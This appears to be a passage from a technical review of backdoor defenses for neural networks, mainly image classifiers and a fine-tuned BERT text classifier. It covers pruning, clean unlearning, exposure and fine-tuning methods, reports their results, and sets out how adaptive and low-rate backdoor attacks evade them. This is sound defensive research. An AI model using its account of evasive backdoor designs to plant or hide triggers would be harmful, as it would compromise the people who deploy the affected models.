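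RNP is one of several methods that learn a mask over the network. Adversarial Neuron Pruning, from 2021, prunes neurons that are vulnerable to small worst-case disturbances, and RNP's published code builds on its code. A later variant, adversarial weight masking, disturbs the input images instead and adds a penalty that pushes mask values toward zero. RNP replaces the small disturbance with an ascent that has no size limit. Its recovery objective has no penalty pushing mask values toward zero, so a filter's mask value falls only if turning the filter down improves the damaged model's performance on clean images.

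### One run from start to finish

The team's code page, *Code for ICML 2023 Paper "Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense"*, includes the log of a complete run. The model is a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor, and the attacker poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images. The defender has 500 clean images and processes them in batches of 128, so each pass updates the weights four times. The run took about seven and a half minutes, including testing.

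The figures below are percentages. The first column is accuracy on the 500 defense images, and the second is accuracy on clean test images.

| Point in the run | Defense images | Clean test images | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original backdoored model | – | 93.40 | 100.00 |
| Unlearning, pass 1 | 97.80 | 93.42 | 100.00 |
| Unlearning, pass 7 | 92.20 | 89.91 | 100.00 |
| Unlearning, pass 9 | 67.00 | 75.86 | 100.00 |
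| Unlearning, pass 10 | 45.40 | 40.16 | 100.00 |
| Unlearning, pass 13 (end) | 19.80 | 33.68 | 100.00 |
| Recovery, pass 3 | 23.20 | 61.38 | 100.00 |
| Recovery, pass 7 | 34.60 | 70.53 | 47.91 |
| Recovery, pass 20 (end) | 65.20 | 84.02 | 69.88 |

The ascent has little effect for several passes, then clean accuracy collapses in two or three. The code cuts the step size to a tenth after pass 10, which slows the collapse, and stops once accuracy on the defense images is below 20%, twice the chance level for ten classes. The exposed model still classifies a third of the test images correctly, so it hasn't entirely forgotten the clean task. The ASR stays at 100% throughout, and the loss on triggered images at zero to four decimal places.

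During recovery, the ASR drops by half over the first seven passes, then climbs back to around 70% while clean accuracy keeps improving. Stopping here would leave a worse classifier than the original, with a backdoor that still works most of the time. Weakening filters in the exposed model is evidently a poor way to remove its backdoor.

The same mask works far better as a list of what to cut from the original. The log gives results for a series of rising thresholds:

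| Threshold | Filters pruned | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 93.40 | 100.00 |
| 0.00 | 12 | 93.47 | 99.86 |
| 0.05 | 14 | 93.40 | 99.82 |
| 0.10 | 18 | 93.38 | 98.76 |
| 0.15 | 21 | 93.40 | 47.96 |
| 0.20 | 24 | 92.80 | 6.61 |
| 0.25 | 28 | 92.70 | 4.24 |
| 0.30 | 32 | 92.77 | 1.72 |

Pruning the twelve filters with a mask value of exactly zero, the most suspicious value, had almost no effect on the backdoor. Pruning six filters with values between 0.10 and 0.20 then cut the ASR from 98.76% to 6.61%. Perhaps the first twelve had little to do with the trigger and only interfered with the network after gradient ascent had damaged them. Or perhaps the backdoor is spread across many filters and keeps working until enough of them are removed. Because the pruning was cumulative, the results fit both explanations. Either way, the mask value ranks filters poorly by their contribution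 to the backdoor, even though the filters it flags include the ones that matter.

A real defender cannot measure ASR, and clean accuracy is little help in choosing a threshold because it stays between 92.7% and 93.5% at every threshold in the table. The model pruned at 0.10 is slightly more accurate on clean data than the one pruned at 0.30, yet its backdoor is practically intact. It is safer to keep pruning until clean accuracy falls by as much as the defender can tolerate, but this gives no direct sign that the backdoor has gone.

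### Fine unlearning, coarse recovery

Li and colleagues describe the procedure as asymmetric because unlearning works at the level of neurons and recovery at the level of filters. "Neuron level" here means that every weight can change. A ResNet-18 has over 11 million weights and fewer than 5,000 filters, so recovery has far less freedom than unlearning.

They use this mismatch because it exposes the backdoor neurons. If the recovery step could change every weight, it would be ordinary fine-tuning of a damaged model. It could restore clean accuracy by relearning the clean task without changing the backdoor filters, and the defender would not learn which filters to suspect. A mask can't relearn the task, so it can improve accuracy only by turning filters down, which shows the defender which ones to suspect. The mask also suits the small amount of data because it has few values to fit, and 500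 images are very few for fitting millions of weights.

Li and colleagues compared all four pairings of neuron-level and filter-level steps, and neuron-level unlearning with filter-level recovery worked best. The other pairings could fail for different reasons. If both steps work on filters, unlearning can only scale whole filters down, and recovery can scale the same ones back up, which leads back toward the original model. If both steps work on individual weights, recovery can relearn what was unlearned. Filter-level unlearning followed by neuron-level recovery damages the network crudely, and its recovery step doesn't score filters.

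The drawback of this choice is that each filter has a single mask value, so the defender has to keep or delete a whole filter even when the network uses it for both clean images and the trigger.

### Results on twelve attacks

The main test used CIFAR-10, 500 clean images and twelve attacks. On average, the ASR fell from 96.34% to 5.03% and clean accuracy from 93.54% to 92.18%. Li and colleagues pruned 41 neurons (called filters above), about 1% of the network, from the BadNets model, and its ASR fell to 0.20%.

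The average is more impressive because the attacks are so varied. The code page lists a dozen attacks, including the patch, overlay and warp described earlier. In some of the others, such as SIG and the label-consistent attack, the poisoned training images keep their correct labels, so a person checking the labels would find nothing wrong. Another attack plants the backdoor by slightly changing the weights of a trained model. The results suggest that not having to guess the trigger is an advantage.

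Two features of the set-up probably helped. First, the code draws the 500 defense images at random from the training set, so the model has already seen them and starts with higher accuracy on them than on new images. Someone who downloads a model from a stranger would have to collect their own images. Second, the example run uses a poisoning rate of 10%, which is high and favors the method.

Other groups have had less success with RNP. In CIFAR-10 tests by Lin and colleagues, it left an average ASR of 29.28% and had no effect on SIG, while Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, got the ASR for SIG down to 1.52%. When they measured accuracy by class after RNP had repaired a model with a label-consistent backdoor, one class had lost 13.8 points, although overall clean accuracy had fallen by only 2.05 points. The average drop of a point or two in the original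 results could hide a similar loss.

### More data and longer unlearning

Li and colleagues found that having more clean images doesn't always give a defender a better result. This is odd for a method that has to estimate thousands of mask values from a few hundred images.

Part of the explanation may be that a larger dataset means more weight updates per pass. In the example run, ten passes over 500 images made 40 updates, which took an intact model down to 40% accuracy on test images. With 5,000 images and the same batch size, a single pass makes 40 updates. The log records accuracy once per pass, and if the code checks its stopping rule only then, a larger dataset makes it much easier to overshoot the stopping point. The updates aren't strictly comparable, because more varied images pull the weights in more directions, but settings tuned for 500 images may not suit 5,000.

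Li and colleagues also found that too many epochs of unlearning harm the defense. After accuracy reaches its floor, the loss can keep rising and the weights keep changing. The recovery step can only uncover clean behavior that the weights still encode. Once unlearning has damaged the clean filters badly enough, turning down other filters won't restore accuracy, and the mask begins to reflect that damage more than the backdoor.

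The window can be narrow. In the log, accuracy on test images fell from 86.69% after eight passes to 40.16% after ten. But the defender can monitor accuracy on the defense images throughout, so the length of the ascent is easier to set than the pruning threshold.

### Adaptive attacks and stated limits

An attacker who knows that the defender will use RNP can design the backdoor to evade it, and Li and colleagues test two such adaptive attacks. The obvious strategy is to route the backdoor through filters that are essential to clean accuracy. The recovery step would then keep those filters' mask values high to restore clean accuracy, so the pruning step would leave them in place. If the defender pruned them anyway, clean accuracy would fall.

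One of the twelve attacks on the code page already goes some way in this direction. A-Blend, a version of the Blended attack, comes from a paper on circumventing defenses that rely on poisoned and clean images being separable inside the network. RNP relies on a related separation between filters. A-Blend wasn't designed against RNP, but it is a fairer test than older attacks designed without such defenses in mind.

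One of the two limits Li and colleagues report is that RNP becomes unreliable when the attacker has poisoned 1% of the training data or less. This is a serious restriction because attackers have good reason to poison little of the data, and the original Blended attack could succeed with about 0.02%. The cause may be that a weaker or less concentrated backdoor does not dominate the exposed model in the way the recovery step needs, but this is a guess.

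The method also does poorly on EfficientNet, a family of compact image networks. These networks rely heavily on filters that each process only one channel of the previous layer, so a single mask value there controls a much smaller part of the computation than in a ResNet. This may make it harder for the recovery step to isolate the backdoor by switching off a few dozen filters.

Both limits matter when interpreting the 2024 survey *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, in which RNP had a high median ASR. The survey covers poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10% and four architectures, one of them an EfficientNet. The defender has 2, 10 or 100 images per class, or as few as 20 images in total on CIFAR-10. Many of these tests are therefore harder than any in the main 2023 results. However, a defender usually can't tell how much of the training data was poisoned, and so can't tell whether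 a given model is within the range where RNP works.

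## Using clean unlearning to expose a backdoor

Reconstructive Neuron Pruning discards the unlearned model after identifying which filters to prune. *Expose Before You Defend* (EBYD) keeps this model as an "exposed model" and runs other defenses on it, since a backdoor should be easier to find in a network where little else still works.

The idea comes from an appendix to the 2023 paper on Reconstructive Neuron Pruning, in which Li and colleagues tried older defenses on unlearned models. Fine-pruning, for example, left an average ASR of about 50% across ten attacks on CIFAR-10 when applied to the backdoored models, but only 4% when applied to the unlearned ones.

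### The loss and its cap

To keep the loss from growing without limit during gradient ascent, EBYD adds a cap, $\gamma$, to the clean unlearning objective:

$$\max_{\theta_c}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_d}\,\big|\,\mathcal{L}\big(f(x;\theta_c\cup\theta_b),\,y\big)-\gamma\,\big|$$

As written, this formula does the opposite of unlearning. An intact model has a loss near zero, far below $\gamma$, so increasing the distance from $\gamma$ makes the loss even smaller. Minimizing that distance would instead raise the loss to $\gamma$ and keep it there, as intended. The formula also changes only the clean weights $\theta_c$, which a defender can't identify in advance.

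Li and colleagues use a simpler procedure in the appendix. They run ordinary gradient ascent on 500 clean images and stop once clean accuracy falls below 10% or the loss exceeds 40. Guessing among ten classes gives a loss of $\ln 10$, about 2.3, whereas a loss of 40 means the model gives the true class a probability of about $4\times10^{-18}$. The loss limit guards against numerical breakdown but is too loose to keep the model near random guessing.

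### Reading off the target label

Li and colleagues claim that features linked to the trigger dominate an exposed model's behavior, and that the model predicts the target label for any input, with or without the trigger.

If the exposed model predicts the target label for every input, the defender can find that label by running clean images through the model and seeing which class it predicts most often. Neural Cleanse can then reconstruct a trigger for that class alone. Without the label, it needs one optimization per class, which means ten on CIFAR-10 and a thousand on the full ImageNet dataset.

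The clearest test of this is in the 2023 paper. Across ten attacks, the unlearned model's most common prediction was always the backdoor's target label. Neural Cleanse identified that label 63.5% of the time on average when run on the original models, and 98.5% of the time when run on the unlearned models.

However, the target was class 0 in all of these attacks. A badly damaged network may end up predicting one class for reasons unrelated to a backdoor. If that class often happened to be class 0, the method would look better than it is. Repeating the test with different target labels would show whether this is the case.

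A model without a backdoor is a bigger problem, because it too will have a most common prediction. Li and colleagues suggest treating the exposed label as a sign that a backdoor exists, but their results tables list only backdoored models, so the rate of false alarms is unknown. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses and found that researchers report too little about how defenses behave when there is no attack. More than 73% of the defenses had been tested on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

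Identifying the target label also assumes there is only one. In an "all-to-all" attack, the trigger makes the model predict the class after the true one, so no single class should dominate the predictions.

### Four ways to expose a backdoor

Clean unlearning is one of four exposure techniques that Li and colleagues compare. The others also damage the model's handling of clean images:

- **Adversarial weight perturbation** multiplies weights by factors close to 1, choosing the factors that raise the loss on clean images the most.
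- **Confusion fine-tuning** trains the model on clean images with random labels.
- **Pruning** removes the neurons that are most active on clean images, the reverse of fine-pruning.

In *BaDExpert*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2023) had already produced such a model by fine-tuning on wrong labels. They moved each label to the next class and trained for one pass with a small step size. Clean accuracy fell by about 50 points while the ASR barely changed. With a step size ten times larger, both fell to nearly zero. The same procedure can therefore expose a backdoor or erase it, depending on the step size, and a defender who can't measure ASR won't know which has happened.

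To compare the techniques, Li and colleagues define the Backdoor Exposure Metric (BEM). They measure ASR and clean accuracy (CA) over the first $t$ epochs of exposure and compute

$$\text{BEM}=\frac{\frac1t\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\big(\text{ASR}_i-\text{CA}_i\big)}{\frac1t\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\text{ASR}_i}=1-\frac{\overline{\text{CA}}}{\overline{\text{ASR}}},$$

where the bars denote averages over those epochs. A backdoored model that nobody has tampered with scores about 0.07, because its clean accuracy is nearly as high as its ASR. A model with an ASR of 100% and no clean accuracy scores 1.

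These are the scores for ten attacks on CIFAR-10:

| Technique | Average BEM | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean unlearning | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 0.88 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Confusion fine-tuning | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Pruning | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

The main advantage of clean unlearning is its consistency across attacks. Weight perturbation scores higher on four of the ten attacks, including BadNets and WaNet, but much lower on a few others. Pruning comes last, even though Li and colleagues chose how much to prune partly by looking at the ASR, which a real defender couldn't do.

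The metric depends only on the ratio of clean accuracy to ASR, so it can stay high even when the backdoor has weakened. A model with an ASR of 50% and a clean accuracy of 4% also scores 0.92. The highest scores are also hard to reconcile with the claim that an exposed model predicts the target label for any input. On CIFAR-10, such a model would still classify the target class correctly, which is a tenth of the test images, so it would score 0.90. Clean unlearning scores 0.99 on three attacks. Either those models also misclassify the target class, or Li and colleagues excluded that class when they measured clean accuracy.

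### BAN: detecting backdoors with noise on the weights

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BAN*, built a detector on much the same idea as weight perturbation, and they did test it on clean models. They look for noise $\delta$ on the weights $w$ and $\xi$ on the biases $b$ (the constants that a network adds at each neuron) that raises the loss on clean images as far as possible, with a limit $\epsilon$ on its size:

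$$\max_{|\delta|,\,|\xi|\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}_{D_d}\big((1+\delta)\odot w,\ (1+\xi)\odot b\big)$$

The noise should scatter a clean model's wrong predictions over many classes but push many of a backdoored model's wrong predictions toward the target label, because the backdoor offers a shortcut to that class. Clean unlearning works similarly but doesn't limit how far each weight can move.

The noise alone gave results that varied a lot from one search to the next, so Xu and colleagues added a mask. Let $g(x)$ be the features just before the final layer and $f_L$ the final layer itself. They learn a mask $m$ by solving

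$$\min_m\ \mathcal{L}\big(f_L(g(x)\odot m),y\big)-\mathcal{L}\big(f_L(g(x)\odot(1-m)),y\big)+\lambda\,|m|.$$

The mask $m$ keeps the features that the model needs to classify clean images correctly, and the last term keeps the mask small. The defender then applies the noise, uses $1-m$ to pass only the remaining features to the final layer, and checks whether the predictions concentrate in one class.

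Xu and colleagues tested BAN on CIFAR-10 with three network architectures and five attacks, using 20 models for each combination, plus 20 clean models per architecture. BAN was correct 97.22% of the time on average, compared with 60.56% for Neural Cleanse. Neither method flagged any of the 60 clean models, but Neural Cleanse missed most of the newer attacks. These results support the idea that damaging a model can distinguish backdoored models from clean ones, though they don't show that unlimited gradient ascent would do so as reliably.

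### Detection with an exposed model

In EBYD, Li and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on models exposed by clean unlearning, and it detected the backdoor under all ten attacks. On the original models, its detection rate averaged 52%. The paper gives that average as 68%, but the ten figures in the row add up to 520.

STRIP, a method from 2019, looks for triggered inputs instead of backdoored models. It blends an incoming image with a series of clean ones and uses entropy to measure how much the predictions vary. Predictions should change from blend to blend for a clean image but stay on the target label for a triggered one, so low entropy suggests a trigger. To combine STRIP with EBYD, the defender uses the exposed model in place of the original.

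Li and colleagues score STRIP by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random triggered image as more suspicious than a random clean one. Random guessing would score 50%. The averages below come from their table because the paper's text matches several of them to the wrong technique.

| Model that STRIP runs on | Average AUROC (%) |
|---|---|
| Original backdoored model | 53.91 |
| Exposed by pruning | 70.49 |
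| Exposed by confusion fine-tuning | 87.92 |
| Exposed by weight perturbation | 89.59 |
| Exposed by clean unlearning | 90.94 |

Plain STRIP was little better than guessing on average, but its scores varied widely, from 28.65% on SIG to 97.82% on an attack labeled Adv. After clean unlearning, the lowest score was 81.29%, again on SIG, and the score on Adv fell slightly to 92.93%.

This improvement is also evidence against the literal claim that an exposed model always predicts the target label. If it did so with confidence, clean images would have low entropy too, and STRIP could not distinguish them from triggered ones. More likely, the exposed model tends to predict the target label on clean images but does so with much higher confidence when the trigger is present.

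Xie and colleagues use their exposed model more directly, by checking how confident it is in the class that the original model predicts for each incoming image. High confidence suggests that the image contains the trigger, because the exposed model should no longer be able to classify clean images. They also check a copy of the model fine-tuned on correct labels, whose prediction should differ from the original's when the trigger is present. With 2,000 clean images, the method achieved an average AUROC of 99.0% over twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, compared with 70.2% for plain STRIP.

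The paper also tests the detector against harder attacks. When an attacker altered the trigger so that the exposed model responded to it less, the AUROC fell to 87.0%, though the altered trigger worked only 73.5% of the time to begin with. All-to-all attacks, which should be hard for any method that separates the backdoor from normal classification, lowered the AUROC only to 95.5%. The amount of clean data mattered more. With just 100 clean images, the AUROC for the Blended attack was 72.9%.

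### Removal with an exposed model

Li and colleagues also ran four removal methods on CIFAR-10 models, with and without exposure. The methods were fine-tuning, Adversarial Neuron Pruning, the last two steps of Reconstructive Neuron Pruning ("recover-and-prune"), and a version of Anti-Backdoor Learning that reconstructs a trigger and then unlearns it. The figures are average ASRs over ten attacks, in percent.

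| Removal method | No exposure | Pruning | Confusion fine-tuning | Weight perturbation | Clean unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 38.29 | 31.53 | 33.46 | 17.16 | 6.88 |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 9.61 | 4.08 | 3.60 | 3.90 | 2.73 |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 37.57 | 28.58 | 3.38 | 2.23 | 10.68 |
| Recover-and-prune | 7.53 | 3.14 | 2.80 | 2.46 | 1.37 |

Every kind of exposure helped every method on average, and clean unlearning helped most for three of the four methods. Anti-Backdoor Learning was the exception because of a single attack, Adv, which had an ASR of 94.57%. The other nine attacks averaged about 1.4%.

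Exposure has little effect on clean accuracy when recover-and-prune follows it, with an average of 91.40% compared with 91.04% without exposure. When fine-tuning follows exposure, average clean accuracy is lower, at 89.69% compared with 92.20% for fine-tuning alone, and on Adv it falls from 91.94% to 81.88%. Pruning goes back to the original weights, whereas fine-tuning has to repair the weights that exposure damaged.

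Some baseline results are puzzling. In the 2023 ablation, recovery without unlearning had no effect on a BadNets backdoor. Here the same steps without exposure left an ASR of 30.70% on BadNets and much lower ASRs on most other attacks. Adversarial Neuron Pruning left an ASR of 6.56% on Adv in one of the paper's comparisons and 53.32% in another, though both used the same dataset and number of clean images. Differences of a few points between methods therefore mean little, but the drop from 38.29% to 6.88% for fine-tuning is too large to dismiss.

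The results were weaker on larger images. On a 20-class subset of ImageNet, clean unlearning followed by recover-and-prune lowered the average ASR from 91.89% to 10.08% and clean accuracy from 78.98% to 75.09%. The SIG attack still succeeded 16.20% of the time.

All of these accuracy costs are for models with a backdoor, and a defender often won't know whether there is one. *TARE* (2026) gives the expected cost as

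$$(1-p)\,c_{\text{clean}}+p\,c_{\text{def}},$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model has a backdoor, $c_{\text{def}}$ is the accuracy lost if it does, and $c_{\text{clean}}$ is the accuracy lost if it doesn't. The two costs can be very different. In tests with BadNets, fine-tuning cost a never-poisoned twin 13% as much accuracy as it cost the backdoored model, while the defense SAU cost the twin 194% as much. EBYD has no figures for $c_{\text{clean}}$.

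### Why does fine-tuning an exposed model work?

Fine-tuning an exposed model on only clean images removes most of its response to the trigger, even though it doesn't specifically target the backdoor neurons. Li and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning repurposes these neurons to recover the lost clean accuracy, but they acknowledge that the mechanism still needs investigation.

*Selective Amnesia* (2022) offers a possible explanation, based on a defense that also makes a model forget before retraining it. Without unlearning, the loss is already low, which makes recovery useless and keeps plain fine-tuning from moving the weights much. After forgetting, the loss is large, so the weights have to move much further to reduce it, which gives training more chance to overwrite the backdoor.

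The EBYD averages fit this fairly well. Clean unlearning and weight perturbation have the highest exposure scores and leave the lowest ASRs after fine-tuning. Pruning and confusion fine-tuning reduce clean accuracy less and make little difference to the ASR. BAN's removal step also fits this pattern. Xu and colleagues fine-tune the model on its ordinary loss plus half its loss under adversarial noise, so training always has a large error to correct. Over five attacks, this left an average ASR of 2.21%, compared with 38.76% for plain fine-tuning.

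A large loss can't be the whole explanation. In the example run of Reconstructive Neuron Pruning, recovery also started from a damaged model but left most of the backdoor working. That recovery could only scale filters down, whereas fine-tuning can change every weight, and this difference may matter as much as the size of the loss.

The benefit of exposing the backdoor also depends on how well fine-tuning works without it. On BadNets, plain fine-tuning left an ASR of 1.48% in the tests by Lin and colleagues, 22.13% in EBYD and 87.81% in BAN, where Xu and colleagues deliberately used a small step size. With better settings, plain fine-tuning might close part of the gap.

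### Weaker results on text

Li and colleagues also tested EBYD on BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, which they fine-tuned to classify text. The triggers in the six attacks include a meaningless word such as "cf", a whole sentence and an unusual sentence structure. After a few epochs of clean unlearning, accuracy dropped while the ASR changed little, as it had with images.

They then applied recover-and-prune and compared it with fine-tuning and with ONION, a filter that deletes words that another language model scores as out of place. Each cell gives average clean accuracy, then average ASR, in percent.

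| Dataset | ONION | Fine-tuning | EBYD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 88.65 / 41.35 | 86.69 / 43.12 | 88.67 / 24.09 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 90.28 / 40.13 | 87.57 / 23.12 | 90.94 / 21.93 |
| Twitter (posts) | 87.76 / 64.40 | 90.65 / 33.75 | 93.51 / 16.98 |
| AG's News (news topics) | 93.04 / 45.51 | 89.69 / 22.94 | 91.09 / 18.67 |

EBYD had the lowest average ASR on all four datasets, but these figures were far above the 1.37% it reached on images. On IMDB it beat fine-tuning by just over one percentage point. ONION's averages were high mostly because of the inserted-sentence and unusual-structure triggers, which don't rely on a single odd word. ONION did better than EBYD on three of the four datasets against an attack that plants the trigger word's effect in separate layers of the network. On SST-2, for example, the ASR was 16.17% with ONION and 41.47% with EBYD.

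Part of the remaining ASR may be ordinary error. All the datasets except AG's News have only two classes, so any mistake on a text from the non-target class counts as a successful attack. A classifier with 89% accuracy would have an ASR of around 11% even with no backdoor, if its errors fell evenly on both classes. That would account for nearly half of the 24.09% on SST-2. Ordinary error explains much less of the 18.67% that EBYD left on AG's News, where mistakes can fall into any of three wrong classes.

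## Two-Stage Backdoor Defense: zeroing the weights that change most

Two-Stage Backdoor Defense (TSBD), which Lin and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, uses clean unlearning only as a measurement. The defender runs unlearning on a copy of the model, records how far each weight moved, and discards the copy. The defender then returns to the original model, zeroes many of the weights that moved most, and fine-tunes it with a penalty meant to keep the backdoor from coming back. Zeroing weights is finer-grained than Reconstructive Neuron Pruning (RNP), which deletes whole filters.

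### Two observations

The method grew out of an experiment that a defender couldn't run, because it needs triggered images. Lin and colleagues applied clean unlearning and poison unlearning separately to the same backdoored models and measured how much each neuron changed. They call this measure Neuron Weight Change (NWC). For neuron $k$ in layer $l$, it is

$$\text{NWC}^{(l)}_k=\sum_{i}\big|\theta^{(l)}_{ul,\,ki}-\theta^{(l)}_{bd,\,ki}\big|,$$

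where $\theta_{bd}$ is a weight in the backdoored model, $\theta_{ul}$ is the same weight after unlearning, and the sum runs over all the neuron's weights. If a neuron has three weights and unlearning moves them by 0.2, −0.1 and 0, its NWC is 0.3.

Neurons that changed a lot when the model forgot clean images also tended to change a lot when it forgot the trigger. Lin and colleagues show this positive correlation between neuron weight changes (NWCs) in the last convolutional layer of CIFAR-10 models under four attacks. A defender who can run only clean unlearning can therefore estimate which neurons poison unlearning would have changed. The NWC ranking also matched a ranking based on the real trigger better than four rival rankings did.

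The second observation is that during one epoch of clean unlearning, neurons in the backdoored models had larger average gradient norms than neurons in a clean model. The gradient norm measures how steeply the loss changes as the weights change. Lin and colleagues call the backdoored models' neurons "more active" and conclude that a defender should keep the gradient norm small while repairing the model.

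This second step is weaker than the first. A large gradient norm may be only a side effect of having a backdoor, so reducing it might not remove the backdoor. Lin and colleagues also changed their definition of "more active", from a larger change in the gradient norm in the preprint to the norm itself in the published version. The method and main results stayed the same. The published version adds tests of the penalty's settings, a test on a larger network, running times and a link to the code.

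### From the unlearned copy to the repaired model

With the default settings, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run gradient ascent on a copy of the model, using the defense data and a step size of 0.0001, until clean accuracy is 10% or lower.
2. Compute the NWC of every neuron and select the top 15%.
3. Pool all the weights of the selected neurons and find the 70% that changed most. Set these weights to zero in the original backdoored model.
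4. Fine-tune that model on the defense data for 20 epochs, with a step size of 0.01 and a penalty on the gradient norm.

If every neuron had the same number of weights, step 3 would zero 10.5% of the network. But a typical filter in the last block of a ResNet-18 has 4,608 weights, and one in the first block has 576. NWC adds up the changes without dividing by the number of weights, so a large filter can get a high score even if each of its weights changes only a little. A ranking that pools all the layers would therefore favor late filters, whether or not they have more to do with the trigger.

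Lin and colleagues keep some of the selected neurons' weights because they expect these neurons to contribute to clean accuracy too. They pool these neurons' weights and zero the 70% that changed most, so a neuron can lose nearly all of its weights or only a few.

### Fine-tuning with a penalty on the gradient

The loss for the last step adds the gradient norm to the usual cross-entropy loss $\mathcal{L}_{ce}$:

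$$\mathcal{L}_{ft}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{ce}(\theta)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{ce}(\theta)\big\|_2$$

The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second favors weights at which the loss is nearly flat, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly it does so.

Minimizing the second term exactly would require second derivatives, which describe how the gradient itself changes as the weights move. These are expensive to compute for a network with millions of weights. Lin and colleagues instead use an approximation that Zhao, Zhang and Hu described in *Penalizing Gradient Norm for Efficiently Improving Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022). At each update, the defender computes the ordinary gradient $g_1$, takes a temporary step of length $r$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and computes a second gradient $g_2$ there. The difference between the two gradients shows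 how the slope changes in that direction, which is the information the second derivatives would have supplied. The defender then returns to the starting point and updates the weights using the mixture

$$g=(1-\alpha)\,g_1+\alpha\,g_2,\qquad \alpha=\lambda/r.$$

Lin and colleagues set $r=0.05$ and $\alpha=0.7$, which corresponds to $\lambda=0.035$. Each update needs two gradients instead of one.

With $\alpha=1$, the procedure is the same as sharpness-aware minimization, a widely used method for training networks to generalize better. FT-SAM, a 2023 defense, already used this method to fine-tune backdoored models. It is the defense most similar to this stage of TSBD, but Lin and colleagues don't include it among the eight defenses they compare with their own, so it is hard to tell how much their version of the penalty adds.

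### Results on eight attacks

The main test uses the same CIFAR-10 set-up as the earlier comparison of fine-tuning and fine-pruning, with 2,500 clean images. It adds three attacks to those already described. Input-aware and SSBA both generate a different trigger for each image, and SSBA's triggers are nearly invisible. LF uses a smooth, low-frequency pattern as its trigger. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then ASR, in percent.

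| Attack | No defense | Fine-tuning | TSBD |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.32 / 95.03 | 89.96 / 1.48 | 90.72 / 1.31 |
| Blended | 93.47 / 99.92 | 92.78 / 96.11 | 91.61 / 2.61 |
| Input-aware | 90.67 / 98.26 | 93.12 / 1.72 | 93.06 / 1.94 |
| LF | 93.19 / 99.28 | 92.37 / 78.44 | 91.20 / 2.64 |
| SIG | 84.48 / 98.27 | 90.80 / 2.37 | 90.41 / 1.27 |
| SSBA | 92.88 / 97.86 | 92.14 / 74.79 | 91.57 / 1.66 |
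| Trojan | 93.42 / 100.00 | 92.42 / 5.99 | 91.76 / 5.06 |
| WaNet | 91.25 / 89.73 | 93.48 / 17.10 | 93.26 / 0.88 |
| Average | 91.34 / 97.29 | 92.13 / 34.75 | 91.70 / 2.18 |

The main argument for TSBD is its consistency across attacks. Its average ASR was 2.18%, while the next best defense in the comparison, I-BAU, averaged 17.44%. TSBD's advantage over plain fine-tuning comes from half of the attacks. The two methods are within about a point of each other on BadNets, Input-aware, SIG and Trojan, but fine-tuning leaves the Blended, LF and SSBA backdoors mostly working and the WaNet backdoor partly working.

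Small differences in these figures mean little. Lin and colleagues give no error bars, and the ASR for BadNets is 1.31% in this comparison but 1.37% in three others with the same settings.

The comparison with RNP, which left an average ASR of 29.28%, also needs some care, since Lin and colleagues gave RNP only 250 images because it did poorly with 2,500. In a separate test, they ran TSBD with 250 images as well. It left an average ASR of 2.93% and a clean accuracy of 86.42%, compared with 88.99% for RNP. With equal data, TSBD still removes far more of the backdoors but loses more accuracy.

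### Does the defense improve the model?

Average clean accuracy rose from 91.34% to 91.70%, which Lin and colleagues cite as evidence that TSBD removes backdoors with the least harm to clean accuracy. The rise comes from the models attacked with WaNet, Input-aware and SIG, which gained 2.01, 2.39 and 5.93 points. The other five models lost about 1.5 points on average.

*TARE* traces two of these gains, for WaNet and Input-aware, to the default attack settings that Lin and colleagues used from BackdoorBench, a standard software benchmark for backdoor research. Those settings train the network for 100 epochs but schedule the first reduction in step size at epoch 100, so the reduction never takes effect. The models are therefore undertrained, and further training on clean images improves them whether or not it removes a backdoor. Without those two models, average accuracy falls from 91.46% to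 91.21%. SIG is a separate case because the attack itself had reduced the model's accuracy.

*TARE* also reports rerunning the TSBD code on WaNet models and on never-poisoned twins, which were trained with the same recipe but with at most ten poisoned images. With the original schedule, the defense raised accuracy by 2.90 points on the backdoored models and 1.11 points on the twins. With a schedule that did reduce the step size, accuracy fell by 2.59 points on the twins and by 0.43 points on the backdoored models, the latter too small a loss to distinguish from zero.

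The rerun supports the claim that TSBD removes the WaNet backdoor. In all nine runs where the attack had initially worked, the final ASR was 5% or lower. The result for the twins is less encouraging for someone who applies the defense as a precaution. Lin and colleagues concluded from their tests on clean models that TSBD barely harms them, but the twins lost 2.59 points, which is more than most of the backdoored models in the table lost.

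### Other datasets, networks and amounts of data

On Tiny ImageNet, TSBD lowered the average ASR over seven attacks from 99.19% to 1.01%, and clean accuracy fell from 56.22% to 53.83%. Fine-tuning alone left an ASR of 40.94%. SIG is excluded because it poisons only images that already belong to the target class. With 200 classes, those make up 0.5% of the training set, too few to reach a 10% poisoning rate.

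The results on German traffic signs were similar, with an average ASR of 0.93% and a loss of about half a point of accuracy. Neural Cleanse did nearly as well, at 1.50%. On VGG19, an older type of convolutional network, TSBD left an average ASR of 5.06%. Adversarial Neuron Pruning left only 0.93% on the same models, though with accuracy almost four points lower. TSBD's worst result on VGG19 was 13.29% against the Input-aware attack, about the same as plain fine-tuning.

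Lin and colleagues also tested TSBD against two attacks on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. For Input-aware, the ASR fell from 92.30% to 4.43% and accuracy fell by 5.5 points. For WaNet, the ASR fell from 80.95% to 1.59% and accuracy fell by less than one point.

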